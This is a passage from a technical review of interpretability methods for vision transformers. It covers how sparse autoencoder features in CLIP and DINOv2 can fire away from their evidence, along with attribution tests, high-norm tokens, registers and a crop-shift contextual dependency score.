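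*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the position vectors, so if a feature fires partly because a patch is near the top of the frame, the map won't show that. Kim and colleagues reduce each patch's many scores to one by taking the length of the score vector, which is never negative, so a patch that suppresses the feature can look like evidence for it.

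### The insertion test

Han and colleagues tested CaFE on CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP with 14-pixel patches, after training an SAE on 500 million ImageNet patches for each layer. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds patches from the original, highest score first. If $S_m$ is the image with the first $m$ of $n$ patches in place, the area under the resulting curve is roughly

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{a(S_m)}{a(I)}$$

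In an invented example with four patches and a full activation of 10, an order that restores the activation to 6, 9, 10 and 10 scores 0.88, while one that restores it to 1, 2, 6 and 10 scores 0.48.

Patches ranked by attribution generally restored the activation faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation map. AttnLRP performed best, with integrated gradients a close second. Attribution helped modestly even for features that fired on their apparent evidence.

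This is good evidence that the most active patches are often not the best ones for explaining why a feature fired. But the activation map is a weak baseline, since it isn't meant to rank patches by how much they caused the feature to fire. A stronger baseline would add patches in order of their distance from the hotspot, starting with the nearest. If attribution couldn't beat that, it would offer little more than a wider crop around the hotspot.

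The early steps of the test also use mostly blank images, so fill artefacts can distort their results. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on tests of this kind because they could find none that separated the effects of unnatural images from a fault in the model or in the attribution method.

Insertion tests only whether patches are sufficient. Deleting them from the full image would test whether they are necessary, but Han and colleagues explain in a poster that they left out the deletion results. Removing the patches at the selected location immediately set the feature to zero, so all the methods got the same score. This could be trivial, because an activation can't survive at a token that has been dropped. But if they covered the pixels and kept the token, the result would mean that the patch at that location was necessary. A more informative test would keep that patch and delete only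 the high-scoring patches elsewhere.

### What the maps revealed

For the "Despair" feature, that would mean covering the spilled pills and leaving the bare floor visible. If the activation on the floor then collapsed, that would confirm that the pills were driving it. Han and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the feature fires only when pills appear together with a frowning face. Attribution can't establish this, because it divides up an activation that did occur and doesn't show what would happen without the face. Testing the claim requires the four conditions from the occlusion tests, with the pills and the face each visible or covered.

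Han and colleagues say the "roaring face" feature needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. The attribution maps make that a reasonable hypothesis, but Han and colleagues report no images in which they covered the eyes to see whether the feature stopped firing.

Attribution can also make a feature's label more specific. The patches that most activate one layer-20 feature come from scenes with knights, so the feature could be responding to the armour or to the scene around it. Kim and colleagues found that the attribution concentrated on the armour's metal surfaces and structure.

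Attribution helps most with features of the class token, since they have no hotspot to crop. It traced one such feature to green areas across the image, and others to white and brown fur or a beige glow. Without attribution, a researcher could only look at the top images and guess what they had in common.

### How common the mismatches are

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the effective receptive field. Features with these misleading hotspots were scarce before layer 9 and reached about 14 percent at layer 22.

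The early cases are partly a matter of definition, because they were all class-token features, which can't fire near their evidence. If the 100 features behind the later figure were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 22 percent. But they may not have been random, since they are described as the "first 100" features in the paper and the "first 100 random" features on the poster. The SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations from the start of the dictionary alone, so the first features may well be broader than the rest.

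Han and colleagues acknowledge that the flagging was subjective. They give no measure of how well reviewers agreed, and any error in the attribution would also change the count.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, about 86 percent of the reviewed features in layer 22 fired near their evidence, so for most features the hotspot is a reasonable place to start looking. But a crop of the hotspot might not be enough to activate them. A feature could fire on a snout, draw most of its evidence from the snout and still need the rest of the head.

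### From attribution to intervention

The word "Causal" in the method's original name overstates what attribution can show. In their later paper, Kim and colleagues kept the acronym but changed "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored". They describe insertion as a proxy for sufficiency and say they don't claim formal causal identification.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) moves towards testing causes directly. It starts from a class-token feature and uses gradients to find patch features that are both active and influential. It then combines their SAE decoder directions, changes the patch vectors along the combined direction, and uses a separate network to turn the result back into an image. The supporting patch features can differ in their activation patterns and in their effects when changed, so a single heatmap may hide several distinct contributions.

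The reconstructed image makes the change visible, but it also depends on the network that generates it. If a dog's ears change along with its snout, the feature may involve both, or the generating network may have learned which ears and snouts usually occur together. Editing the original photograph and measuring the feature again would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Where a unit fires most and where it matters most

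CaFE starts from images that activate a feature strongly. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, can instead select images where a unit contributed most to the output. It passes relevance back from a class score only through chosen units, which shows how much a unit contributed to the score and which pixels that contribution came from. The images ranked highest by this relevance can differ from the ones that activate the unit most.

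In one case, the CNN VGG-16 recognised a safe partly from a watermark on the photograph. The images that most activated the units responsible showed white strokes, while the images where those units mattered most showed written characters. One of the units also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. "White strokes" is therefore a better description of what activates that unit. "Written characters" describes its main use, but wouldn't lead someone to expect it to respond to a puma.

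Units can fire in similar places and have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues found several units that responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls, and that would have looked redundant from activation maps alone. But the units for round buttons had positive relevance for the answer "remote control", while a unit for keyboard keys had negative relevance.

Showing example images alongside the maps also helped people. In a user study with 25 participants per method, people judged whether a black border around a picture had affected a classifier's answer. With Concept Relevance Propagation, they were right 89 percent of the time when the border had affected the answer and 73 percent when it hadn't. With integrated gradients, they were right 54 and 50 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, yet that group was the most confident. The integrated-gradients maps explained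 the whole class prediction, so the study doesn't show that a map for a single feature would be equally unhelpful, but it is a good reason to publish such maps with examples.

### DINOv2 without attention

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, found that removing attention from a vision transformer does less damage than one would expect if late patch tokens depended heavily on one another. They replaced the attention in DINOv2's 12 layers, one layer at a time, with small networks that process each patch token separately. At each stage they trained the new layers to match the structure of the original activations, and at the end they trained the whole network to classify ImageNet pictures.

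| Network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 81.0% |
| Attention replaced gradually, matching DINOv2 | 72.6% or 73.0%, depending on the measure of similarity |
| Same procedure, matching an untrained network | 70.4% or 68.2% |
| Attention replaced all at once, with no matching | 68.7% |

Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that image classification doesn't require tokens to communicate, but they note in their appendix that the last layer still combines all the tokens to choose a label. The converted network can therefore add up evidence from separate patches, much as Brendel and Bethge's BagNets do. The conversion also raises the error rate from 19 to about 27 percent.

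The result is weak evidence about the features of the original DINOv2. Matching an untrained network gave up to 70.4 percent, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on copying what DINOv2 had learned. The experiment shows that a network can classify most of these pictures without mixing patches, but not that DINOv2 itself does so. Subramaniam and colleagues also doubt that the result would hold for tasks such as labelling every pixel.

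Attention maps are more direct evidence. In most of DINOv2's layers, tokens attended mainly to themselves and their neighbours. That fits the finding that most CLIP features fire near the part of the image that triggers them, though CLIP is a different model. But a token with a small attention weight can still contribute a lot if its value vector is large, and a little mixing in each layer adds up over 12 layers.

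The converted network could not reproduce some DINOv2 features, such as the ones from Fel and colleagues that stop firing when a nearby animal is removed. In the converted network, a patch token depends only on its own pixels and position until the final step, so removing a rabbit could not change the token for the grass beside it. One way to test individual features would be to train a small network to predict each of DINOv2's SAE features from the pixels and position of a single patch. The features it predicts well would be the best candidates for purely local ones.

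## Why a feature can fire away from what it depends on

Attribution can show that a feature's hotspot is far from its cause, but not why. Han and colleagues found this separation more often in CLIP's later layers. It has at least four possible explanations: the model may store information about the whole image in background tokens, a feature may fire around the object it responds to, a feature may track position or a property of the whole scene, and the SAE may leave gaps in a feature's map.

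### Background patches that hold whole-image information

A few patch tokens in large vision transformers have vectors about ten times as long as the rest, as Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). The length of a vector is called its norm:

$$\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37 percent had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain backgrounds.

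To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict various things from a single token.

| What the probe predicts | From an ordinary token | From a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
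| Bird species | 18.6% correct | 84.9% correct |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Model of car | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches and held far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to reuse tokens whose patches add little, and store and process whole-image information in them. The probes show that these tokens contain this information, but not that later layers use it.

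A hotspot can land on a high-norm token simply because the token's vector is long. Before the offset and the cut-off at zero, an SAE feature's value is a dot product, which grows with the length of the token's vector. Suppose the feature's encoder direction has length 1. An ordinary token of length 50 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to that direction gives a value of 25. A high-norm token of length 500 with a cosine similarity of only 0.08 gives 40, so the hotspot lands there even though the token hardly matches the feature. Some SAEs read tokens after the model's final normalization layer, which removes this effect by evening out the lengths, but these tokens may still hold information about the rest of the image.

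Plotting each token's norm, measured before the final normalization, beside the activation map can reveal this case. If the hotspot is on a featureless patch with a norm far above the others, a crop of that patch probably won't show what caused the activation. Ro and colleagues found that high-norm tokens in CLIP jump when the frame moves slightly, so the hotspot may jump too.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to put this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the output. After training with registers, DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a model trained on labelled images) no longer had high-norm patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. A method that finds objects from patch tokens improved from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on one benchmark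 with DINOv2, but did slightly worse with OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by identifying the neurons that create high-norm tokens in an existing model and editing them to imitate registers.

Whether a model needs registers is harder to predict than the original work suggested. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. But Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. In the base-size OpenCLIP, a probe identified the image's class from 69.5 percent of high-norm tokens and 59.2 percent of ordinary ones. In the small DINOv2, which has no true high-norm tokens, probing the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms worked barely better than probing the rest. Every model has a top 2 percent,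 so it's worth checking that the norms form two separate groups before attributing a hotspot to high-norm tokens.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in DINOv2-L that received much of the class token's attention but did not have high norms, so an attention map doesn't reliably show which patches have high norms. The pattern also changes in transformers that progressively merge patches. In one of these, PVT-b2, the high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for identifying the class.

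Registers don't make the remaining patch tokens purely local. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, argue that the class token and the patch tokens still interfere with each other because the same weights process both. Giving them separate weights in some layers improved average segmentation scores by up to 2.2 points. They suppressed high-norm tokens by changing the attention mechanism instead of adding registers, so patch tokens can still be improved even when their norms look normal.

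### What registers contribute

An obvious way to find out what registers do is to set them to zero and see how the model's performance changes. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares this with three gentler replacements, made after every layer: the registers' average values over many images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers from other images. The table gives the results for small versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Classification is the percentage of correct labels, and segmentation is a score for how well the model labels each patch.

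| Registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Set to zero | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average values | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers greatly reduces performance on these tasks, but replacing their content with another image's barely affects it. A vector of zeros is as unusual an input for the later layers as a black square is for the first one. The tasks therefore need something that resembles a register, but not the information the registers hold about this particular image.

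An individual feature could still depend on that information. With registers from other images, the patch tokens in DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.952 to the originals. If two vectors have the same length, the size of their difference as a share of that length is

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta} = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.952} \approx 0.31$$

A 31 percent change could easily switch a feature on or off. In DINOv3 the similarity was 0.998, which corresponds to a change of only about 6 percent. Swapping in registers from another image and measuring a particular feature would test whether that feature uses the registers.

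*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail et al., 2026) trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens. It concluded that register features represent high-level concepts, while high-norm tokens carry texture and background.

The conclusion about high-norm tokens is doubtful. Varma and colleagues labelled each feature by having an AI model caption the patches where it fired most strongly. High-norm tokens usually sit on plain background, so the captions would probably mention background and texture whatever the tokens contained. Comparing the features with CLIP's text concepts gave similar labels, which is some independent support. But Varma and colleagues used the small DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true high-norm tokens, so the 2.37 percent of tokens they selected for having the largest norms may have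 been ordinary.

Varma and colleagues' intervention results are also hard to interpret. Removing the five strongest register features from each image reduced the similarity to the model's original output by 48.17 percent, compared with 0.31 percent for the high-norm tokens. But removing the five weakest register features reduced it by 47.05 percent, so it hardly mattered which features they removed. They suggest that the model can lose one register without failing, but not more. In their test, replacing one register with its average had almost no effect, and replacing two reduced the similarity by about 0.5. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers with averages in a DINOv2 model of the same size, and the patch tokens kept a similarity of 0.96. The two results conflict, perhaps because the teams calculated or inserted the averages differently.

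### Features that fire around an object

High-norm tokens can't explain every hotspot on the background. Fel and colleagues found features that fire around an animal, which they call "Elsewhere" features, in a DINOv2 model with four registers. The activation maps of these features cover much of the image.

They found the features by asking which ones matter most for naming an image. They first trained their SAE dictionary on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Each feature's direction had to be a weighted average of real token vectors, which makes the dictionary more consistent between training runs. The features together accounted for over 88 percent of the variance in the tokens. They then calculated each feature's importance for a class:

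$$\text{importance}_{i,c} = \bar{z}_i \, (d_i \cdot w_c)$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ over all tokens, $d_i$ is its direction in the SAE's decoder, and $w_c$ is a linear classifier's weight vector for class $c$. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, an "Elsewhere" feature was among the three most important.

The measure favours features that cover a large area. A feature with an activation of 1 on 200 patches has the same average as one with an activation of 5 on 40 patches. Averaging is reasonable because the classifier also uses the average of the patch tokens, along with the class token. But an "Elsewhere" feature can rank highly without being a strong sign of a rabbit at any single patch.

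To find what the features depended on, Fel and colleagues used a masking method called RISE. It hides random parts of the image, runs the model and records the feature's activation. After 8,000 runs, each location's score is the average activation over the runs in which that location was visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[a(I \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

Here $m$ is a random mask and $m_i = 1$ means that location $i$ is visible. In a hypothetical example, a feature scores 8 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden. If the masks hide the rabbit half the time, independently of what else they hide, the rabbit's location scores 8 and every location in the grass scores 4. The masking map therefore highlights the rabbit, even if the feature never fires there.

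In their examples, Fel and colleagues found that the activation maps covered the surroundings, while the masking maps highlighted the animal. They interpret the features as meaning roughly "the object is in the picture, but not here", and suggest that spreading the evidence this way helps the classifier when something partly hides the object.

The published evidence is mostly pictures. It shows convincingly that a feature can fire in one place because of something in another, but Fel and colleagues don't report how many of the 32,000 features do this or how reliably each one does. It is also unclear from the pictures what such a feature represents. A feature that fires around a rabbit might mark the surroundings of a rabbit, of any animal, or of any large object in the middle of a photograph. The masks themselves could also disturb the feature, as any form of occlusion could.

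An object-shaped gap in the activation map suggests an "Elsewhere" feature, but an ordinary grass detector would leave the same gap. Only the grass detector still fires on a photograph of the same kind of grass without a rabbit.

### Position and whole-scene properties

A crop is also misleading when a feature responds to a patch's position in the image. A feature for the left edge of the image would have hotspots on door frames, tree trunks and half-visible people, and someone looking at the crops might not see what they have in common.

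Fel and colleagues searched for such features by averaging each feature's activation at every token position over 1.4 million images. Dividing these averages by their sum gives the share $p_t$ of the feature's activation that falls on position $t$. The entropy of the shares measures how widely the feature spreads:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires at only one position has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally at all of the model's 261 tokens has an entropy of $\log 261$, or about 5.6. Most features had high entropy, but some fired only in a narrow part of the frame. Three other features were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

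*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a similar search in a transformer trained on labelled images. In early layers, position features fired on particular rows, columns or single patches. In deeper layers, their maps were more diffuse. Together they covered the whole grid.

Averaging a feature's maps over many unrelated photographs is therefore a good first check. But a concentrated average doesn't prove that the feature encodes position, because photographs have typical layouts, and a sky feature, for example, will fire mostly near the top. Flipping the photographs upside down should distinguish the two cases. The sky feature's hotspot will move to the bottom with the sky, while the hotspot of a feature for the top of the frame will stay where it is. Mirroring the photographs provides the same test for left and right.

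Other features describe the scene as a whole. Fel and colleagues found hundreds that fired only on registers and one that fired only on the class token. The register features seemed to respond to properties such as motion blur, lighting, lens distortion and artistic style. Like class-token features, they have no hotspot to crop, and an SAE trained only on patch tokens would miss them.

Those labels come from looking at example images. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in DINOv3. They gave each feature a small group of directions, called a block, instead of a single direction, so that it could represent several kinds of variation. They then rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around them. One block's strength followed the scene's measured brightness at every height of the sun. This block was active on patch tokens, so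 a feature for scene lighting can have a hotspot that looks like a response to an object.

Covering one region at a time may have little effect on such a feature, as with the two dogs' snouts. A better test is to darken or blur the whole photograph while leaving its contents in place. If the activation changes steadily with the amount of darkening or blur, the label should describe brightness or blur, not whatever is under the hotspot.

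### Gaps left by the sparse autoencoder

The SAE itself can also make a feature look more localized than it is. Suppose that every patch of a lawn contains some amount $c$ of a "lawn" direction with length 1. Ignoring the other features, the best activation $f$ under the training objective with a sparsity penalty minimizes

$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which gives

$$f = \max(c - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

If $\lambda$ is 2 and four neighbouring patches have $c$ equal to 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, their activations are 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0. All four patches contain the lawn direction, but the map has a hotspot and two gaps. A cap on the number of active features can leave similar gaps, for instance where flowers in the grass activate other features more strongly.

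This idea began as a conjecture about language models. A feature such as "this text is in English" applies to a whole passage, but the SAE is penalized for activating it at each word. The SAE may therefore activate the feature only where it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, so its activations would look arbitrary.

Nobody appears to have isolated this effect in a vision model. In the closest experiment, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that activation maps from ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 often had holes inside the objects they should cover. They attribute this to the training objective as a whole, not just its sparsity penalty. The objective treats each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches wouldn't change the objective's value, and nothing in it favours a connected region over scattered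 pieces.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's features into a smooth group and a local group. The training objective penalizes differences between neighbouring patches in the smooth group and encourages them in the local group. With 16 active features per patch, a score for how well the best feature matches each labelled concept rose from 57.5 to 65.4, and a measure of how consistently the features follow the labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction got worse, and the share of the variance in the tokens that it explained fell from 70.4 to 52.4 percent.

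If a tight limit on active features were the main cause of the holes, a looser limit should reduce them. Mencattini and colleagues raised the limit for ordinary SAEs from 8 to 256 features per patch, and the concept score fell from 58.0 to 48.0. This is evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture, but it isn't conclusive. The score falls both when a feature misses part of its region and when it fires outside it, so the lower score doesn't show whether the holes closed. Each limit also required training a new SAE, which may have learned different features.

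Spatial-SAE's smoother maps make it harder to locate what caused a feature to fire. In the main version, the encoder computes a patch's smooth features from the surrounding patches and ignores the patch itself, so a feature can be active at a patch whose own token contains no trace of it. This fills holes in the feature's map, but it adds another step at which a feature can fire away from what it depends on.

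Holes can also appear because an SAE divides one concept among several features. When Fel and colleagues studied curves in the CNN InceptionV1 in their block-based work, each SAE feature covered only a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered all of them. In DINOv3, blocks also gave smoother maps than single directions. A gap at the nose in a "rabbit face" map may therefore mean that a separate nose feature fires there instead.

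The feature's value before the cut-off helps distinguish these explanations. If it is nearly as high in the gap as in the surrounding patches, the cut-off or the cap probably created the gap, and the feature covers a wider region than its map shows. If the value is low, the next step is to check which other features are active in the gap. If one of them fills the same gap in many images and has a similar decoder direction, it is probably another part of the same concept.

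## Shifting the frame to measure dependence on context

Occlusion and attribution examine one feature at a time, but an SAE for a vision model can have tens of thousands of features. Ro and colleagues designed the Contextual Dependency Score to rank all the features in a dictionary. It uses the same comparison of overlapping crops that separated CLIP's stable features from its unstable ones. Both crops are ordinary photographs with nothing covered, so researchers don't have to choose what to fill a covered area with.

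### Two crops of one photograph

For CLIP-B/16, which has a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, the procedure is:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Resize each image to 240 by 240 pixels, which is one patch wider and taller than the model's input.
3. Cut one 224-pixel crop from the top left corner and another from the bottom right.
4. Run the model and the SAE on both crops, and keep the feature's activations at the patches that appear in both.
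5. Measure how far the activation map has moved between the crops.
6. Average the result over the five images.

The shared patches form a 13 by 13 grid and contain identical pixels in both crops. A feature that depended only on the pixels of its own patch would therefore have the same map over these patches in both crops.

Step 5 uses the earth mover's distance. It treats each map as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels, measured here in patches. The score for feature $j$ is

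$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,D} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \text{EMD}\!\left(\frac{M_1^{(m)}}{\sum M_1^{(m)}},\ \frac{M_2^{(m)}}{\sum M_2^{(m)}}\right), \qquad D = (p - s)\sqrt{2}$$

where $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ are the feature's maps over the shared patches of image $m$, $k$ is the number of images, $p$ is the number of patches along one side of the full grid, and $s$ is the shift in patches. Dividing by $D$, the diagonal of the shared grid, puts models with different grids on one scale.

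As an invented example, suppose the shared grid is only 3 by 3 and the two maps are

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps add up to 8. In the first, 0.75 of the activation is in the centre and 0.25 is at the right edge. In the second, half is in the centre and half is in the bottom right corner. The rearrangement with the least total movement shifts the 0.25 at the right edge down by one patch, which adds 0.25 to the distance, and shifts another 0.25 diagonally from the centre to the corner, which adds $0.25 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$. The total distance is 0.60, and dividing it by $3\sqrt{2}$ gives a score of 0.14 for this image. If the other four images score 0.02 each, the feature's final score is only 0.04, so a jump in one image out of five is easy to miss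 in the average.

Ro and colleagues took their images from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. Their method would need only two runs of the model per image for a dictionary of any size, because each run gives the activations of every feature at once. Zhou and colleagues' occlusion maps took about 5,000 runs per image.

### Scores in three CLIP models

Ro and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer of each of three CLIP models, with about 30 active features per token. In all three models, most features' scores formed a peak near zero, and the rest formed smaller, separate peaks at higher values. They set each model's threshold just above the main peak.

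| Model | Threshold | Threshold as a distance | Low-scoring features | High-scoring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 patches | 17,329 | 7,247 (29%) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 patches | 27,887 | 4,881 (15%) |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.13 | 4.2 patches | 22,323 | 10,445 (32%) |

The last model is a version of CLIP-L/14 that takes larger images. The gap between the peaks suggests that there are different kinds of feature, not a continuum divided by the threshold, but it doesn't establish that they differ in their dependence on context. Ro and colleagues found that low-scoring features usually fired on a specific object or visual property. High-scoring features had diffuse maps, and their top images often had less in common, though some sets were clearly related.

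### High-norm tokens and high scores

The idea for the score came from seeing high-norm tokens jump when the frame moves slightly. Ro and colleagues measured how far the class token's attention moved when the frame shifted by one patch, separately for high-norm and ordinary tokens. In CLIP-B/16, attention to high-norm tokens moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for ordinary tokens. The pattern was the same in DINOv2 (7.0 and 0.6), DeiT-III (6.0 and 0.4) and SigLIP2, another model trained to match images with text (7.2 and 3.8).

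Part of the gap comes from the number of tokens being compared. An image has few high-norm tokens, so if one of them appears somewhere else, a large share of the attention on them moves a long way. Ordinary tokens fill most of the grid, and small changes among neighbours add little to the measured shift. A fairer comparison would use an equally small set of ordinary tokens in each crop, such as those with the next-highest norms. But the instability itself is hard to doubt, because two patches picked at random from a 13 by 13 grid are about 6.8 patches apart on average, and the 5.4 patches in CLIP-B/16 are not far below that.

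High-scoring features fire mostly on high-norm tokens. In CLIP-B/16, the high-scoring group had an average activation of 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on ordinary ones. For the low-scoring group, the figures were 10.4 and 31.5. Many high scores therefore probably come from high-norm tokens changing position, which moves the features' activations too.

Ro and colleagues treat this as support for their reading, since high-norm tokens hold information about the whole image. That is plausible but indirect, because the score only measures how unstable the feature's location is. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the location of high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons, with fewer than ten consistently very active at these patches before the norms rise. A slight change in those neurons could move a high-norm token and every feature on it without changing what the features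 represent.

An easy check is to recalculate the score without the high-norm patches in either map. If a feature's score drops sharply, or the feature no longer fires anywhere, its high score reflected where those patches appeared. If the score stays high, the feature is unstable on ordinary patches too, which needs another explanation.

### Removing each group

To find out what the two groups contribute, Ro and colleagues removed one group at a time by subtracting the part of each patch token that the SAE rebuilt from that group's features. They then trained linear models on the result for ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The depth figures are errors in the estimated distances, so lower is better.

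| Model | Features removed | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | High-scoring | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | Low-scoring | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | High-scoring | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | Low-scoring | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
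| | High-scoring | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | Low-scoring | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features roughly halved the segmentation score in CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14 and cut it by more than a third in CLIP-L/14-336px. Removing the high-scoring features made little difference. Results were similar for base-size versions of the other encoders. The score fell from 25.3 to 15.5 in DINOv2, from 26.5 to 8.4 in DeiT-III and from 35.6 to 16.9 in SigLIP2 when the low-scoring features were removed, and removing the high-scoring ones changed it by less than one point in each.

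Ro and colleagues conclude that low-scoring features carry the local information these tasks need. A simpler explanation is that removing these features removes nearly all of the SAE's activation at ordinary patches. If the activations of 31.5 and 1.7 are group totals, as their size suggests, the low-scoring group accounts for about 95 percent of the activation there. Losing that much activation would hurt segmentation whether the features responded to local parts or encoded a stable summary of the surroundings. Removing random groups of features with the same total activation would show how much of the damage comes from the amount removed.

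The depth results are also limited because the linear model received the untouched class token alongside every patch, so it still had a summary of the whole image after either removal. That could explain why removing the supposedly contextual features did not worsen the depth results.

The classification results for CLIP-L/14-336px don't fit neatly with the idea that high-scoring and low-scoring features do separate jobs. Removing either group improved accuracy, and removing the low-scoring features, which are two thirds of the dictionary, improved it more. Ro and colleagues suggest that high-scoring features become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. Their results for other encoders partly support this. In three sizes each of DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2, removing low-scoring features always lowered accuracy, but by less in the larger models.

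The classifier used the average of all the patch tokens, which may also matter. In CLIP-L/14-336px, low-scoring features fired strongly on high-norm tokens (89.3, compared with 50.9 on ordinary ones) and across much of the background. Removing them may have cleared away background content that made the average harder to classify. Both groups of features probably contain enough information to name most objects. If so, the experiment can't show which group the original model relies on, because a new classifier was trained after each removal and could use whatever was left.

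For each condition, Ro and colleagues ran five trials with different training settings and reported the one that did best on the validation set. Chance may therefore explain gains of half a point, but it doesn't explain the large drops in segmentation.

They also trained only one SAE per model, and another could divide the same information differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and paired their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its partner had similar effects on the model's output for only 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the setting. Effects counted as similar if they differed by no more than half the size of the first feature's effect. Li studied single features in DINOv2 and SigLIP, so whole groups in CLIP may be more consistent. Training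 a second SAE would test whether the split and the removal results replicate.

### Position changes too

As Ro and colleagues acknowledge, a shift also changes the position vectors. One might expect features for position to get high scores and pass for contextual ones. For most such features, the opposite is true. Suppose a feature fires only at the fifth patch of the fifth row, whatever the picture shows. When the frame moves by one patch in each direction, the activation moves by $\sqrt{2}$ patches relative to the picture, so in CLIP-B/16 the score is

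$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{13\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{13} \approx 0.077$$

A feature for one whole row moves by a single patch and scores 0.054. This score is well below the threshold of 0.14, so a feature that ignores the picture completely would count as local.

Transformers besides DINOv2 have features like these. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) studied four transformers that add a position vector to each patch at the start, as CLIP does. In an early layer of each, about 20 of 3,840 SAE features responded to particular rows or columns. Shuffling these features' activations among the patches of an image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than swapping them between images at the same positions. The study found no comparable features in models that instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every attention layer.

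Features that respond to the edge of the frame are an exception. The top row of the first crop lies outside the shared region, so a "top edge" feature may leave only a few stray activations in the first map. Normalizing scales these up to a total of 1, so the score can be high because of stray activations alone. If no activations remain, the score is undefined, and the experimenter needs a rule for such cases.

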